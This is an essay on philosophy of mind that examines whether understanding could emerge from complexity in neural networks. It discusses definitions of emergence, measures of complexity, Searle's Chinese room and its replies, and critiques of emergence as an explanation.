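# Emergence from Complexity: Can Scale Alone Produce Understanding, and What Would Explain It?

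## What emergence, complexity and mechanism mean

Emergence means that a whole has a property its parts lack, and has it because of those parts and their organisation. Liquidity is the usual example. Water pours, spreads and takes the shape of a glass, while a single water molecule does none of these things. Scientists and philosophers have applied the idea to ant colonies, economies, living cells and minds, and more recently to artificial neural networks, the kind of program behind today's language models. In discussions of these networks, people often predict that understanding (or intelligence, or consciousness) will emerge once a system is complex enough. Critics reply that this prediction doesn't explain how the outcome comes about. Both sides use words that have several meanings.

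The liquidity of water depends on its molecules, since changing how strongly they attract one another would change the temperature at which water freezes or boils. Liquidity is also new relative to the molecules, because the word "liquid" doesn't apply to a single molecule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* calls these two features dependence and autonomy, and illustrates them with a tornado. A tornado consists only of its physical constituents, yet a person can understand tornadoes fairly well without knowing any particle physics.

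Novelty is the harder half to define. A bucket of water weighs ten kilograms and no molecule in it does, but the weight is only a sum. The philosopher David Chalmers pointed out in *Thoughts on emergence* (1990) that if every property that no single part has counted as emergent, filing cabinets and decks of cards would have plenty of emergent properties. A stricter test requires a new description that works. One can describe water by listing the position and momentum of every molecule. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell explain in *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) that one can instead keep a few bulk quantities, such as pressure and total mass, discard the rest, and still predict how the water will move. This is coarse-graining, which means replacing many low-level details with a few variables that still predict what the system does.

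Carroll and Parola (2024), in *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean*, give the requirement a mathematical form. Let *a* be the full molecular state, let Φ be the map that summarises it, and let *E*(micro) and *E*(macro) be the rules that carry each description forward in time. The summary meets the requirement when Φ(*E*(micro)(*a*)) = *E*(macro)(Φ(*a*)), at least approximately. Most ways of discarding information fail this test. For a fluid, passing it means that following every molecule for a minute and then summarising gives approximately the same answer as summarising first and then running the fluid equations for a minute.

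Mill described emergence before it had a name. In *Of the Composition of Causes*, a chapter of *A System of Logic* (1843), he distinguished two ways in which causes combine. In the first, the joint effect is the sum of the separate effects, as when a body pushed north and east at once ends up where the two pushes would have taken it one after the other. Hydrogen and oxygen combine in the second way, because water shows no trace of the properties of either gas. In 1875 the writer George Henry Lewes, in *Resultants and Emergents*, called an effect a "resultant" if its components can be traced in it and an "emergent" if the steps that produced it are hidden. He added that a mathematical formula might some day express the hidden process, and that water would then no longer have to count as an emergent. The label therefore partly reflected the state of chemistry, which quantum chemistry changed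 in the twentieth century. Water still has properties that hydrogen and oxygen lack, but few people now take it as an example of something that no theory of the parts could explain.

Later philosophers dealt with this by distinguishing kinds of emergence. A property is weakly emergent if it follows in principle from the parts and their rules but is unexpected, or, in the philosopher Mark Bedau's version, if it can be derived only by simulating the system. A property is strongly emergent if it arises from the parts but could not, even in principle, be deduced from complete knowledge of them, which was C. D. Broad's position in 1925. Brute emergence is strong emergence with no further reason why this organisation should produce this property. Liquidity is weakly emergent, while consciousness is the usual candidate for strong emergence. Carroll and Parola argue that if a strongly emergent property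 affected the brain's behaviour, the physics we use to predict what the brain's particles do would have to be wrong or incomplete there. They also warn that it is hard to tell a property that cannot be derived from one that has not been derived yet.

### Four things "complex enough" could measure

Wiesner and Ladyman (2019) argue in *Measuring complexity* that complexity is a collection of features and that no single number captures it. The appeal to emergence conflates at least four quantities.

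The crudest measure of complexity is the number of parts. Standish (2008), in *Concept and Definition of Complexity*, observes that this ranks a car above a bicycle, as it should, but also gives a pile of sand an enormous score. Counting interactions helps in some cases, such as a small group of swarming animals, which is interesting because of how often its few members respond to one another. As Wiesner and Ladyman note, the number of parts or interactions needed for complexity depends on the system, so neither count has a general threshold.

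Another measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that makes a fixed universal computer print a given string of symbols and stop. A string of a million 1s scores very low because, as Arbital's *Algorithmic complexity* explains, the program needs little more than the number 1,000,000. A million coin tosses score about as high as a string of that length can, since no program that prints them is much shorter than the full list. Because random strings score so high, a high score doesn't pick out brains.

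People usually use "complexity" to mean intricate organisation. The physicists Gell-Mann and Lloyd tried to capture this as "effective complexity", the length of a highly compressed description of a thing's regularities, leaving out whatever is random or incidental. Coin tosses and the row of 1s both score low on this measure. But someone has to decide which features are regularities and which are incidental.

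These quantities do not always change together, even when the number of parts is fixed. For example, 1,000 nodes have 499,500 possible pairs and can be connected in different ways.

| Wiring of 1,000 nodes | Links | Shortest description of the wiring | Intricacy of organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No links | 0 | A few words | None |
| Every pair linked | 499,500 | A few words | Almost none |
| A fair coin toss for each pair | About 249,750 | About 499,500 bits | Almost none |
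| A radio with 1,000 components | A few thousand | A circuit diagram | High |

Going from no links to all possible links maximizes the number of interactions but leaves the description as short as before. The coin-toss network has half as many links as the fully connected one but a vastly longer description. The difference comes from the uncertainty of each link, *H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that the link exists. *H* is zero when *p* is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum, one bit, at *p* = ½. The radio is the only one of these systems that does anything, but it doesn't have more links or a longer description than the coin-toss network.

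Someone who argues that a machine will understand because it has as many connections as a brain is comparing the two on a single quantity, and a poor one. The argument is more plausible if it appeals to the machine being "organised in the right way", but then its proponent has to describe that organisation. Definitions of complexity can hide this gap. Wiesner and Ladyman count a system as complex only if it already shows at least one product such as self-organisation or memory. Complex systems then have emergent properties by definition, but this doesn't settle whether understanding is one of them.

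### Mechanisms, and two ways of lacking one

Philosophers of science use "mechanism" more broadly than in everyday speech, where it means clockwork. The usual starting point is *Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000), which defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to an end condition. One of its examples is the channel that lets sodium into a nerve cell. At rest, the inside of the cell is about 70 millivolts negative relative to the outside. A wave of positive charge travels along the cell and repels a positively charged, corkscrew-shaped part of the channel protein. The corkscrew turns and opens a pore. A hairpin-shaped stretch of the protein then moves into the pore, where its pattern of charges makes the opening selective for sodium. Sodium flows in, and the inside of the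 cell becomes positive, peaking at around +50 millivolts.

An account like this predicts what interference would do: if the charges were removed from the corkscrew, the wave should no longer open the pore. A fair test of whether somebody has identified a mechanism is whether they can name the parts, activities and organisation that together produce the phenomenon, and say what would change if any of these changed. Organisation matters as much as the parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) uses it to distinguish a mechanism from a mere aggregate, whose properties are sums of the properties of its parts. A mechanism is also always a mechanism *of* some phenomenon. Some mechanism produces every sentence that a computer prints, but whether the same machinery is a mechanism of understanding is a further question.

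"Without a mechanism" can mean that no mechanism exists or that nobody has identified one. The history of protein synthesis, which Machamer and colleagues trace, illustrates the difference. A protein is a chain of amino acids in a definite order. In 1953 the biochemist Paul Zamecnik drew a diagram of how cells build the chain. It included a source of energy and a site for the work, but no step that put the amino acids in order. Machamer and colleagues call such an account a sketch, a description with black boxes still to fill. In 1954 James Watson proposed that the order came from amino acids dropping into differently shaped holes in RNA. The proposal was clear and plausible, but it was wrong. The RNA in question turned out to be very similar in species whose DNA differed greatly, so its holes could hardly account for their different proteins. Two other kinds of RNA set the order, through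 hydrogen bonding between their bases. In 1953, then, amino acids fell into order "without a mechanism" only in the sense that nobody had identified one, since cells were already using it to make proteins.

A critic who says there is no mechanism by which a large network could come to understand anything may mean that nobody has identified one or that none exists. Most disputes about emergence and understanding depend on which of these is meant. In the first case, an enthusiast can agree and still be right that networks understand, just as cells made proteins before anyone knew how. But someone who cannot say what produces understanding has little ground for predicting that more of the same ingredients will produce it. In the second case, ignorance of a mechanism is not enough to support the claim, and the critic needs an argument that no mechanism of this kind could produce understanding.

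Enthusiasts make the opposite mistake. Brains are physical and they understand, so some physical mechanism of understanding presumably exists, but that doesn't mean a given artificial network contains it.

### Symbols, networks and training

Arguments about machines also rely on the distinction between syntax and semantics. Syntax is the form of symbols and the rules for handling them by form alone. Semantics is what the symbols mean or are about. As Standish describes it, Claude Shannon's theory of communication deals only with syntax. It assigns a message of probability *p* the information −log₂ *p*, and uses facts such as "e" being more common than "q" in English, regardless of what the message is about. An English sentence means something to a person who speaks English and nothing to a person who has never encountered the language, though both see the same letters.

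A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed rule to the total, such as replacing negative totals with zero. The weights, along with a few other adjustable numbers, are the network's parameters. A language model is a network that takes in text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Before training, the weights are random, so the model's predictions are effectively random too.

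Training corrects them against real text. The loss measures how bad the guesses were. For a language model it is again Shannon's quantity, −log *p*, averaged over many tokens, where *p* is the probability that the network gave to the token that came next. With logarithms to base 2, a probability of one half gives a loss of 1 bit, and a probability of 1 in 1,024 gives 10 bits. The training program uses calculus to find, for each weight *w*, the direction in which a small change would lower the loss *L*. It then moves every weight slightly in that direction, replacing *w* with *w* − η ∂*L*/∂*w*, where η is a small step size. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Developers usually then train the model further, on examples of good answers or with rewards for solving tasks, but nobody writes rules of grammar or arithmetic into the weights.

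The scale of a network's training is its number of parameters, amount of data and amount of computation. None of these measures organisation. A trained network can finish a sentence and an untrained copy cannot, although both have the same number of parts and the same connections, and the copy's shortest description is at least as long if its weights are truly random. In research on language models, an "emergent ability" is one that smaller models lack and larger ones have, and that extrapolation from the smaller ones did not predict. Wei and colleagues introduced this usage in 2022. The definition concerns performance at different scales and does not specify what happens inside the network.

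The comparison with water has limits. Krakauer and colleagues distinguish "knowledge-out" emergence, in which many simple, nearly identical components generate structure by following simple rules, from "knowledge-in" emergence, in which a system that adapts or learns takes its structure from a complicated environment. Water is an example of the first kind, while organisms, brains and language models are examples of the second. Water molecules flow without being adjusted individually, whereas training sets each weight in a network to fit a vast body of human writing. For this reason, Krakauer and colleagues ask anyone who claims emergence in a language model to describe both the coarse-grained property and the small-scale mechanisms that produce it.

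## The argument that a complex enough symbol system would understand

A computer handles symbols by their form, so anyone who thinks a computer could understand language has to say where the meaning comes from. Some people think running the right program would be enough. Others think the system must also be very large and complex, and that understanding will emerge once it is. The best-known argument against the claim about programs is the Chinese room, which the philosopher John Searle introduced in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). The claim about size came up largely in replies to that argument.

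Searle's target was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets one burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. If someone asks whether he ate it, the program can answer that he didn't. This isn't stated in the story, but the program's data include general information about restaurants. What Searle calls "strong AI" is the view that a computer has a mind simply because it runs the right program. Supporters of this view held that Schank's program literally understands the story.

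Searle tests this view by imagining himself in the computer's place. He is locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a book of rules in English, which serves as the program. He knows no Chinese, but the rules identify each symbol by its shape and tell him which symbols to hand back when others come in. The people outside call one batch a story, another batch questions about it, and his replies answers to those questions, but he doesn't know this. Searle supposes that the rules are so good that his answers look exactly like a native speaker's. He answers questions in English equally well, and those he understands. He understands none of the Chinese, even though he does everything the program requires. He grants that understanding comes in degrees (he understands French less well than English, and German less well still), but he says the computer has none.

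Schank's programs could answer only a few questions, so readers of the Chinese room argument had to imagine a much more capable program. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* notes that in 2001 Robert Damper still dismissed the argument partly because a program able to hold a conversation in Chinese was close to science fiction. Today's chatbots can hold such conversations, so that reason no longer applies.

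Ten years after the original paper, Searle, in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (1990), restated the argument as a short deduction:

1. Computer programs are formal, which is to say syntactic.
2. Human minds have mental contents, which is to say semantics.
3. Syntax by itself neither amounts to semantics nor is enough to produce it.
4. Therefore programs by themselves neither amount to minds nor are enough to produce them.

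Searle's argument depends mainly on the claim that syntax is not enough for semantics, which the Chinese room is meant to support. One imagined room can be enough because strong AI holds that every system running the right program understands, so a single system that ran it without understanding would refute strong AI. Searle's conclusion is narrower than people often take it to be. He denies only that a program alone could make a machine think. He believes that brains are machines that think, and he leaves open whether people could build a thinking machine from other materials, provided that it matched what he calls the causal powers of the brain.

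### Who would have to understand Chinese

The man in the room doesn't understand Chinese, but that leaves open whether anything else there does. Supporters of the systems reply say that the whole system does, meaning the man, the rule book, the scratch paper and the stock of symbols together. They compare the man to a computer's central processor, which nobody expects to understand anything.

Searle replies by imagining that the man memorises the rules and the symbols, does all the calculations in his head and walks out of the room. The whole system is now inside him, and he still has no idea which symbol means "hamburger". Searle argues that if the man doesn't understand, the system can't either, because it is only a part of him.

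The last step assumes that if a person lacks an ability, every part of that person lacks it too, a principle Searle doesn't defend. The logician Jack Copeland, whose objection the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, offers a counterexample. Parts of our brains solve tensor equations so that we can catch a cricket ball, yet most people who catch cricket balls couldn't solve a tensor equation. The original room invites an inference from part to whole (the man doesn't understand, so the room doesn't) and the memorising version invites one from whole to part, but neither inference is valid in general.

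Searle anticipates a similar argument from defenders of strong AI, who may say that the man now contains two subsystems, one that understands English and another that understands Chinese. He replies that the two are not remotely alike, because the English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, whereas the Chinese one knows only that one squiggle follows another. But this describes what the man knows about the Chinese symbols, and Searle's opponents already accept that the man knows nothing more. They are asking whether something other than the man understands Chinese.

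Several philosophers have developed this into what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the virtual mind reply. Its supporters say that a running program might create a mind distinct from both the operator and the whole system, much as a game console can run a character who is cleverer than the console's owner. David Cole, who also wrote the encyclopedia's entry, imagines people outside the room asking, in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What is your attitude toward Mao?" The answers would reflect a personality and memories that come from the program and its data, not Searle's own height or opinions. Cole adds that the same program might also answer in Korean as a different character, who denies knowing any Chinese. If there were minds behind these answers, there would be two of them, and neither would be Searle's.

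Cole and Ned Block both compare the man who memorises the rules to a case of multiple personality. John Haugeland objects that Searle confuses two levels. Searle asks what it would be like to carry out, step by step, the operations that produce another mind, but the person carrying them out is only the implementer. Chalmers treats the operator as a "demon" who makes the causal process run, and suggests that the room might contain two mental systems in the same physical space.

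The physicist Roger Penrose finds this very implausible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he doubts that following a procedure could create a disembodied understanding without affecting the follower's own consciousness. But implausibility isn't enough for Searle, who claims to have refuted strong AI and so needs a proof. The virtual mind reply shows a gap in his argument, because the man's ignorance doesn't establish that no understanding is present. Still, the reply gives little reason to think that any is present. Cole's point about height and Mao concerns only who would understand Chinese if somebody did. The only evidence that somebody does is the quality of the answers, and Searle had already objected that the room calls this evidence into question.

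### The Chinese gym and the appeal to size

So far the debate has not depended on the number of parts. Searle's opponents credited the program with understanding, and a program is the same whether it runs on one processor or a thousand. Size became relevant when neural networks became popular again in the 1980s. Their supporters could say that Searle had refuted only the older kind of AI, in which a machine follows explicit rules for symbols one step at a time.

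In *Could a Machine Think?* (1990), published in the same issue of *Scientific American* as Searle's second article, Paul and Patricia Churchland agree with Searle that the Chinese room doesn't understand Chinese, but they reject his argument for it. They expect more from networks, in which millions of simple units work at once. They think Searle's argument wouldn't apply to networks even if it were sound, because following rules for symbols is at most one skill that a network might learn.

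Searle replied with a second thought experiment, the Chinese gym, in which a hall is full of men who speak only English. Each man does the arithmetic of a node or a connection in a network and passes on the result. With suitable adjustments, the hall gives correct answers to questions in Chinese, though nobody in it speaks the language. Searle says that the system as a whole has no way to learn what the words mean.

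Others had already used crowds in this way, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In a Soviet science fiction story of 1961, Anatoly Dneprov has 1,400 mathematics students sit in a stadium and pass binary numbers to their neighbours for four hours. They learn the next day that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese. In 1978 Block imagined the whole population of China phoning one another from lists, in a pattern that matches the firing of neurons in a brain. He doubted that the nation would feel pain if no citizen did. But Cole suggested that if each of his own neurons were conscious, they too would doubt that together they understood English, and they would be mistaken.

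Searle reports the Churchlands as saying that a big enough gym might have mental features that "emerge from the size and complexity of the system", as whole brains have features that single neurons lack. This is the appeal to emergence in its plainest form, but it isn't quite what they wrote. Neither "emerge" nor "complexity" occurs in their discussion of the gym. The Churchlands make two points there. One is that it doesn't matter whether any person in the gym understands Chinese, because no neuron understands English either. The other is a head count. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with over 10³ connections on average, so a fair simulation with one person per neuron and one child running along each connection needs at least

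10¹¹ × 10³ = 10¹⁴ people.

That is the population of more than 10,000 Earths. If somebody assembled such a crowd, with all its pathways "faithfully modeled on the human case", they argue, the natural assumption would be that it could think. They add that this isn't guaranteed, because their theory of how brains work may be wrong.

The argument depends mainly on the condition about pathways, which Searle's summary leaves out. A hundred trillion people passing notes at random could exchange as many messages as the Churchlands' crowd, which is the same size, but nobody would expect them to understand Chinese. The Churchlands expect their crowd to think because it copies the organisation of something that already thinks. One could accept this without accepting that size produces understanding, and without knowing which features of the organisation matter.

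The inventor Ray Kurzweil reached the same figure in 2002. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he asks who is to say that the enlarged room, with a hundred trillion people simulating a Chinese speaker's brain, is not conscious. He is certain that the system would know Chinese. With so many people involved, it is hard to be confident that the crowd lacks a mind, but it would also be hard to say what the last trillion people added.

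Searle grants that mental features might emerge from a big enough gym, but says this possibility "has nothing to do with computation." His reason is that a serial machine can compute any function that a parallel machine can. Suppose two people in the gym each multiply some numbers by their weights, add them up and hand their totals to a third, who combines them. One man could work out both totals in turn and combine them himself, getting the same result more slowly. With enough paper and time, he could do the work of the entire gym. Searle concludes that if the man doesn't come to understand Chinese solely by doing these computations, neither does the gym.

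Anyone who expects understanding to emerge from the size of a computation faces a difficulty. If the computation is what matters, one man with a notebook can carry it out, and the number of people involved makes no difference. If it matters that many physical parts act at the same time, then the program alone is not enough for understanding, which is what Searle set out to show. Believers in emergence can accept this, but they then need to explain what the physical parts contribute.

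Searle's answer is also open to the objections raised against his treatment of the systems reply. The Churchlands insist that it matters how a machine gets from input to output, so equal outputs don't settle the issue for them. Two machines can compute the same function in different ways, as a child can find 12 × 12 by adding up twelves or by remembering a table. But a man who works through the gym's calculation one sum at a time copies more than its outputs, because every number in his notebook depends on the same earlier numbers as it did in the gym. Someone who thinks that the gym understands because of this pattern of dependence should say the same of the man and his notebook together, which is the systems reply again. Searle has shown that adding people doesn't help against his argument, but not that the argument worked in the first place.

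### The luminous room

The Churchlands attack Searle's reasoning with a parallel case from physics. They imagine a critic of James Clerk Maxwell's 1864 suggestion that light consists of electromagnetic waves. The critic answers with axioms of his own: electricity and magnetism are forces, the essential property of light is luminance, and forces by themselves are not enough for luminance. To support the last axiom, he describes a man in a dark room who waves a magnet up and down. If Maxwell is right, the magnet sends out electromagnetic waves and the room should be full of light, but it is pitch black.

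The critic is wrong because the magnet moves about 10¹⁵ times too slowly to produce visible light. A wave's length equals its speed divided by its frequency, so waving the magnet once a second produces waves about 300,000 kilometres long. Green light oscillates about 5.5 × 10¹⁴ times a second and has a wavelength of about 550 nanometres, and our eyes respond only to a narrow band around that wavelength. The waves in the dark room are physically the same kind of wave as light, but they are much too long and too weak to see. The Churchlands conclude that the experiment shows nothing about the nature of light. In their view the Chinese room likewise shows nothing about meaning, since it may look "semantically dark" only to people who don't yet know what meaning consists of.

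This is an effective warning about intuition. The Churchlands add real examples, including William Blake and Goethe, who found it inconceivable that small particles could by themselves constitute light. Searle's sense that shuffling symbols could never amount to understanding may be no more reliable than their intuition about light.

The analogy gives much less support to the view that complexity will supply what the room lacks. Maxwell could do more than ask his critics to be patient. From measurements of electric and magnetic forces, he calculated the speed of his waves, and the result closely matched the known speed of light. His theory identified frequency as the quantity that had to change and explained why changing it would matter. It also rules out some remedies, such as adding more people. If a hundred trillion people in the dark room each waved a magnet once a second, the waves would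 still be 300,000 kilometres long and the room would still be dark, because the frequency would be no higher.

To do for understanding what Maxwell's theory did for light, a theory of complexity would have to specify which kind of complexity the Chinese room has too little of, roughly how much is needed, and why more of it would give symbols meaning. The phrase "complex enough" specifies none of these. The Churchlands have the beginnings of a theory in which the network's architecture matters, and it explains why networks are fast and why they keep working after losing a few connections. But they don't offer it as an account of meaning, and they write that nobody yet knows how the brain manages meaning.

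The analogy also fits oddly with the Churchlands' own opinion of the Chinese room. Maxwell's correct reply is that the dark room does contain feeble light. The matching reply would be that the Chinese room contains feeble understanding, which the Churchlands deny. They offer the luminous room as the defence that old-fashioned symbol-handling AI ought to give. Their own doubts about such machines come from their poor performance on tasks that brains do easily.

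Searle responds to the analogy by arguing that the account of light is causal at every level, whereas formal symbols have no physical powers. A 0 or a 1 can only bring about the next step of a running program. He says future research won't find hidden powers in these symbols, because their only relevant properties are abstract and already known. If "syntax" means the abstract pattern, he argues, it can't cause anything, and the comparison with electromagnetism fails. If it means the physical hardware, the comparison holds but no longer helps strong AI, whose supporters say the hardware is irrelevant. Searle admits it is logically possible for a computer to give off consciousness as it gives off heat, but he considers this scientifically out of the question and says the program wouldn't be the cause in any case.

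His critics reject the choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a parody by Chalmers: recipes are syntactic, syntax isn't sufficient for crumbliness, cakes are crumbly, and so following a recipe isn't sufficient for making a cake. A recipe on a shelf does nothing, but it determines what happens when a cook follows it, just as a program determines what happens in the computer running it. Understanding could depend on the causal organisation that a program sets up in any machine that runs it, rather than on the abstract pattern or the particular hardware. If so, a machine made of beer cans could understand, just as a silicon one could. But cakes also depend on their ingredients, and the dispute is over whether minds do too.

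Searle also argues that it is a logical truth that syntax isn't enough for semantics. He imagines getting bored in the room and reading the Chinese symbols as moves in a chess game, while someone at the window reads them as predictions about the stock market. Since the symbols permit all these readings, he concludes that they have no meaning of their own. This seriously challenges the view that symbols could acquire meaning without any tie to the world, and it is one reason some critics want to give the computer a robot's body. But it doesn't prove that syntax can't produce semantics. The two words mean different things, but so do "liquid" and "a large number of molecules", and molecules can still form a liquid. We can't settle by definition whether syntax can give rise to semantics.

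### How fast and how large a real room would be

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Steven Pinker says that Searle's Chinese room slows mental computation down until we no longer recognise it as understanding, just as the man with the magnet slows electromagnetic waves until we no longer see them as light.

Carrying out such a program by hand would be extremely slow. *The problems with the Chinese room argument* (2019), a blog post, estimates that a brain goes through at least hundreds of billions of events in hearing a question, considering it and replying. A man who did one step a second without sleeping would need about 3,200 years for each hundred billion. A language model that uses 100 billion parameters for every token needs roughly 200 billion multiplications and additions per token, so a man working at the same rate would spend more than 6,000 years on each token.

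The picture of one rule book is just as misleading. A book that listed an answer to every possible question would be impossibly long. Questions of 20 characters, drawn from 3,000 common ones, allow about 10⁶⁹ strings, and even if nearly all of them are nonsense, no library could hold the rest. A usable book would need rules for analysing the question and keeping track of the conversation. Following them by hand to produce a single remark could occupy a whole civilisation for its entire history, though Searle's story lets the reader picture a clerk with a phrase book.

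The philosopher Daniel Dennett went further in *Fast Thinking* (1987). In a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that speed is "of the essence" for intelligence, because a creature that can't work out what is changing around it quickly enough to fend for itself isn't practically intelligent, "however complex you are". On this view, complexity without speed isn't enough for intelligence. Tim Maudlin, by contrast, holds that extreme slowness violates no necessary condition for thinking or consciousness. The encyclopedia points out that Searle was writing about understanding, which is different from being quick-witted. If we met aliens who thought a thousand times faster than we do, we wouldn't conclude that we had never understood our own languages.

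Maudlin seems right about understanding, and this limits how much these numbers help supporters of emergence. Thousands of years and trillions of people are good reasons to distrust a quick verdict either way on whether the system understands, since we have no more experience of minds that size than of mindless systems that size.

### Worlds in which syntax is enough

In *A Logical Hole in the Chinese Room*, the philosopher Michael Shaffer (2009) tries to defeat Searle's argument with emergence alone, without claiming that any actual room or computer understands. He lays the argument out as a series of premises. Six of them describe the room: the occupant knows English but no Chinese, receives Chinese strings and English instructions, and performs as well as a fluent speaker. The next premise, the important one, is that if all of this is possible together, then syntax is not sufficient for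 mental content. Shaffer objects that Searle asserts this link without arguing for it. He is equally critical of the usual systems reply, which he thinks simply asserts the opposite.

Shaffer then describes a possible world, *w*₁, that differs from ours perhaps only in that its laws of nature allow meaning to emerge from "sufficiently rich" systems of syntax. In *w*₁ the occupant of the room still understands no Chinese because her rules aren't rich enough, but she would if they were. Shaffer sees no contradiction in such a world. He compares its emergent meanings to liquidity and remarks that *w*₁ may even be the world we live in. To repair his argument, Searle would have to show that this kind of emergence is impossible, which he hasn't done.

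Donald Nute replied two years later. In *A Logical Hole the Chinese Room Avoids* (2011), Nute argues that Shaffer misread how strong the important premise is. The philosopher Shuyi Feng (2020), in *On a Modal Version of the Chinese Room Argument*, sets out the disagreement in the notation of possible worlds, where □ means "in every possible world" and ◇ means "in at least one". To say that syntax is sufficient for semantics is to say

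□(syntax → semantics).

To deny it is to say only

◇(syntax and no semantics).

Searle's claim that syntax is not sufficient for meaning is that syntax doesn't always produce meaning, but Shaffer took it to be that syntax never does. Being a bird isn't sufficient for being able to fly, because penguins can't, and the fact that robins can doesn't change this. Similarly, a world in which rich syntax does produce meaning doesn't refute the claim that in some world it doesn't.

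Feng thinks Nute is right about this but finds the reply incomplete, because correcting Shaffer's reading doesn't show that the premise is true. A familiar reason for doubt is that the premises cover only the room's occupant, who understands no Chinese, while the conclusion requires that nothing there understands it. The modal version has the same gap as the original argument.

Feng also asks whether Shaffer could win with a stronger claim. In S5, the standard logic for this kind of possibility, whatever is possibly necessary is necessary (◇□*p* → □*p*). So if it is even possible that syntax *must* produce semantics, then it does so in every possible world, and Searle is wrong. But showing that this is possible takes more than failing to notice a contradiction in it. Feng's example is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. When Feng was writing, nobody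 had found a contradiction in the conjecture or in its denial, yet one of the two had to contain one. To show that the conjecture is possibly true, a mathematician would have to show that it is true. Likewise, Shaffer would have to show that syntax must produce semantics, and the argument from possibility would then be unnecessary.

Shaffer's own description of *w*₁ seems to make the weaker claim, since he attributes the emergence to that world's laws of nature, which may not hold in other worlds. In *w*₁, then, syntax together with a special law produces meaning, which Searle could accept while still denying that syntax does so by itself. The extra law also makes the case unlike liquidity, which results from the forces between water molecules without any further law. If *w*₁ matches our world in its symbols, rules and machines, and differs only in having this law, then complete knowledge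 of the symbols, rules and machines wouldn't reveal that meaning emerges there. Meaning in *w*₁ would therefore be strongly emergent, whereas liquidity is weakly emergent.

Shaffer can still conclude that the Chinese room doesn't rule out a symbol system that understands, and anyone who cites it as proof that no computer ever could is claiming too much. Searle himself allowed that a huge gym might have mental features. But we can't infer from this bare possibility how likely such understanding is, how rich a "sufficiently rich" system must be, or whether any machine on Earth comes close. We can also describe, with no more obvious contradiction, a world whose laws make understanding emerge from sufficiently large piles of sand, and nobody takes that as a reason to expect real sand to understand anything. To have a better reason to expect understanding from symbols than from sand, we need some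 account of what the organisation of symbols contributes to meaning.

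## Why critics say the word emergence explains nothing

People who expect understanding to come from complexity often can't explain how it would, and say instead that understanding is an emergent property. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky criticized this in his essay *The Futility of Emergence* (2007). He accepts the phrase "emerges from" when a specific model follows it. For example, chemistry emerges from interactions between atoms, which quantum electrodynamics describes in detail. He objects when people say that intelligence is emergent and think they have explained it. He calls emergence "the junk food of curiosity" because people who use the word this way feel that they have learned something but can't predict anything new.

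The philosopher John Heil makes a related complaint in *Emergence explains nothing and is bad science* (2025). The magazine's introduction to his essay accuses believers in emergence of mistaking "gaps in explanation for gaps in reality". Heil's examples are life and the particles that formed after the Big Bang, and he sets consciousness aside. He also doubts that people who discuss emergence are discussing the same thing. Philosophers who disagree about causation can at least point to the same examples of it, but rival accounts of emergence seem to describe entirely different phenomena.

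These complaints combine several charges, and some are stronger than others.

### Restating the property

Suppose someone asks why a brain understands English and hears that understanding is an emergent property of the brain. On the usual definition, this means that the brain understands English, that no single neuron does, and that the understanding depends on the neurons and their organisation. The person asking probably knew this already and still doesn't know which properties of the neurons matter.

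Yudkowsky suggests testing the word "emergent" by deleting it from a sentence to see whether the meaning changes, or by replacing it with an older word such as "magical". "Understanding is an emergent property of large networks" then becomes "Understanding is a property of large networks" or "Understanding is a magical property of large networks". None of the three sentences explains how a network comes to understand.

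The comparison with magic goes a little too far. If a property is emergent, rearranging the parts should change or destroy it, and no spirit has to be added from outside. The word can also rule out particular explanations. Calling the order in a beehive emergent denies that the queen directs it. Some traffic jams start only because each driver brakes slightly harder than the one in front, and calling such a jam emergent rules out an accident as the cause.

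"Emergent" can therefore classify a phenomenon without explaining it, and many people who use the word intend only to classify. A commenter on *Is Emergence Magic?* (2025), a reply to Yudkowsky, complains that he attacked confused versions of the idea and ignored its leading proponents. A reader commenting on Heil's essay distinguishes two uses of the word. When people call the properties of water emergent, a known mechanism explains those properties. In other cases, they talk as though naming the transition would explain it. The charge that the word is empty succeeds only against this second use, where people offer "emergence" as the whole explanation of how something happens.

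Philosophers who want to use the word for more than classification face a different problem. Jaegwon Kim (2006), in *Emergence*, examines the two conditions that early twentieth-century emergentists accepted. The first is that systems with the same parts in the same arrangement have the same emergent properties. The second is that nobody could derive those properties from the parts. Kim argues that both conditions are essentially negative, because the emergentists held that the first has no explanation, and the second describes only the absence of a relation. Number theory is irreducible to hydrodynamics, and geology to economics, but this gives the two pairs nothing interesting in common. Learning that understanding is irreducible to neurons would likewise tell us very little about how the two are related.

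### Fitting every outcome

Yudkowsky also objects that emergence is compatible with any result. Suppose someone predicts that networks will understand once they are complex enough, and engineers then build one ten times larger than any before it. If it doesn't understand, the person can say it wasn't complex enough, so no failure at any size could refute the prediction.

*Is Emergence Magic?* quotes an exchange in which someone offers Yudkowsky superconductivity and ferromagnetism as perfect examples of emergent phenomena. He replies, "Yes. So are non-superconductivity and non-ferromagnetism." This is doubtful as a point about definitions. A copper wire at room temperature doesn't superconduct, but neither do its atoms, so the wire hasn't gained a new property. The reply works better as a description of how people protect their predictions.

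A supporter can make the prediction testable by committing to a range. Suppose she gives even odds that a threshold of size exists, and thinks that if it does, it is equally likely to fall within each of the next ten tenfold increases. Suppose too that we have a reliable test of understanding. After *k* increases without success, the probability that a threshold exists is

½(1 − *k*/10) ÷ [½(1 − *k*/10) + ½] = (10 − *k*)/(20 − *k*).

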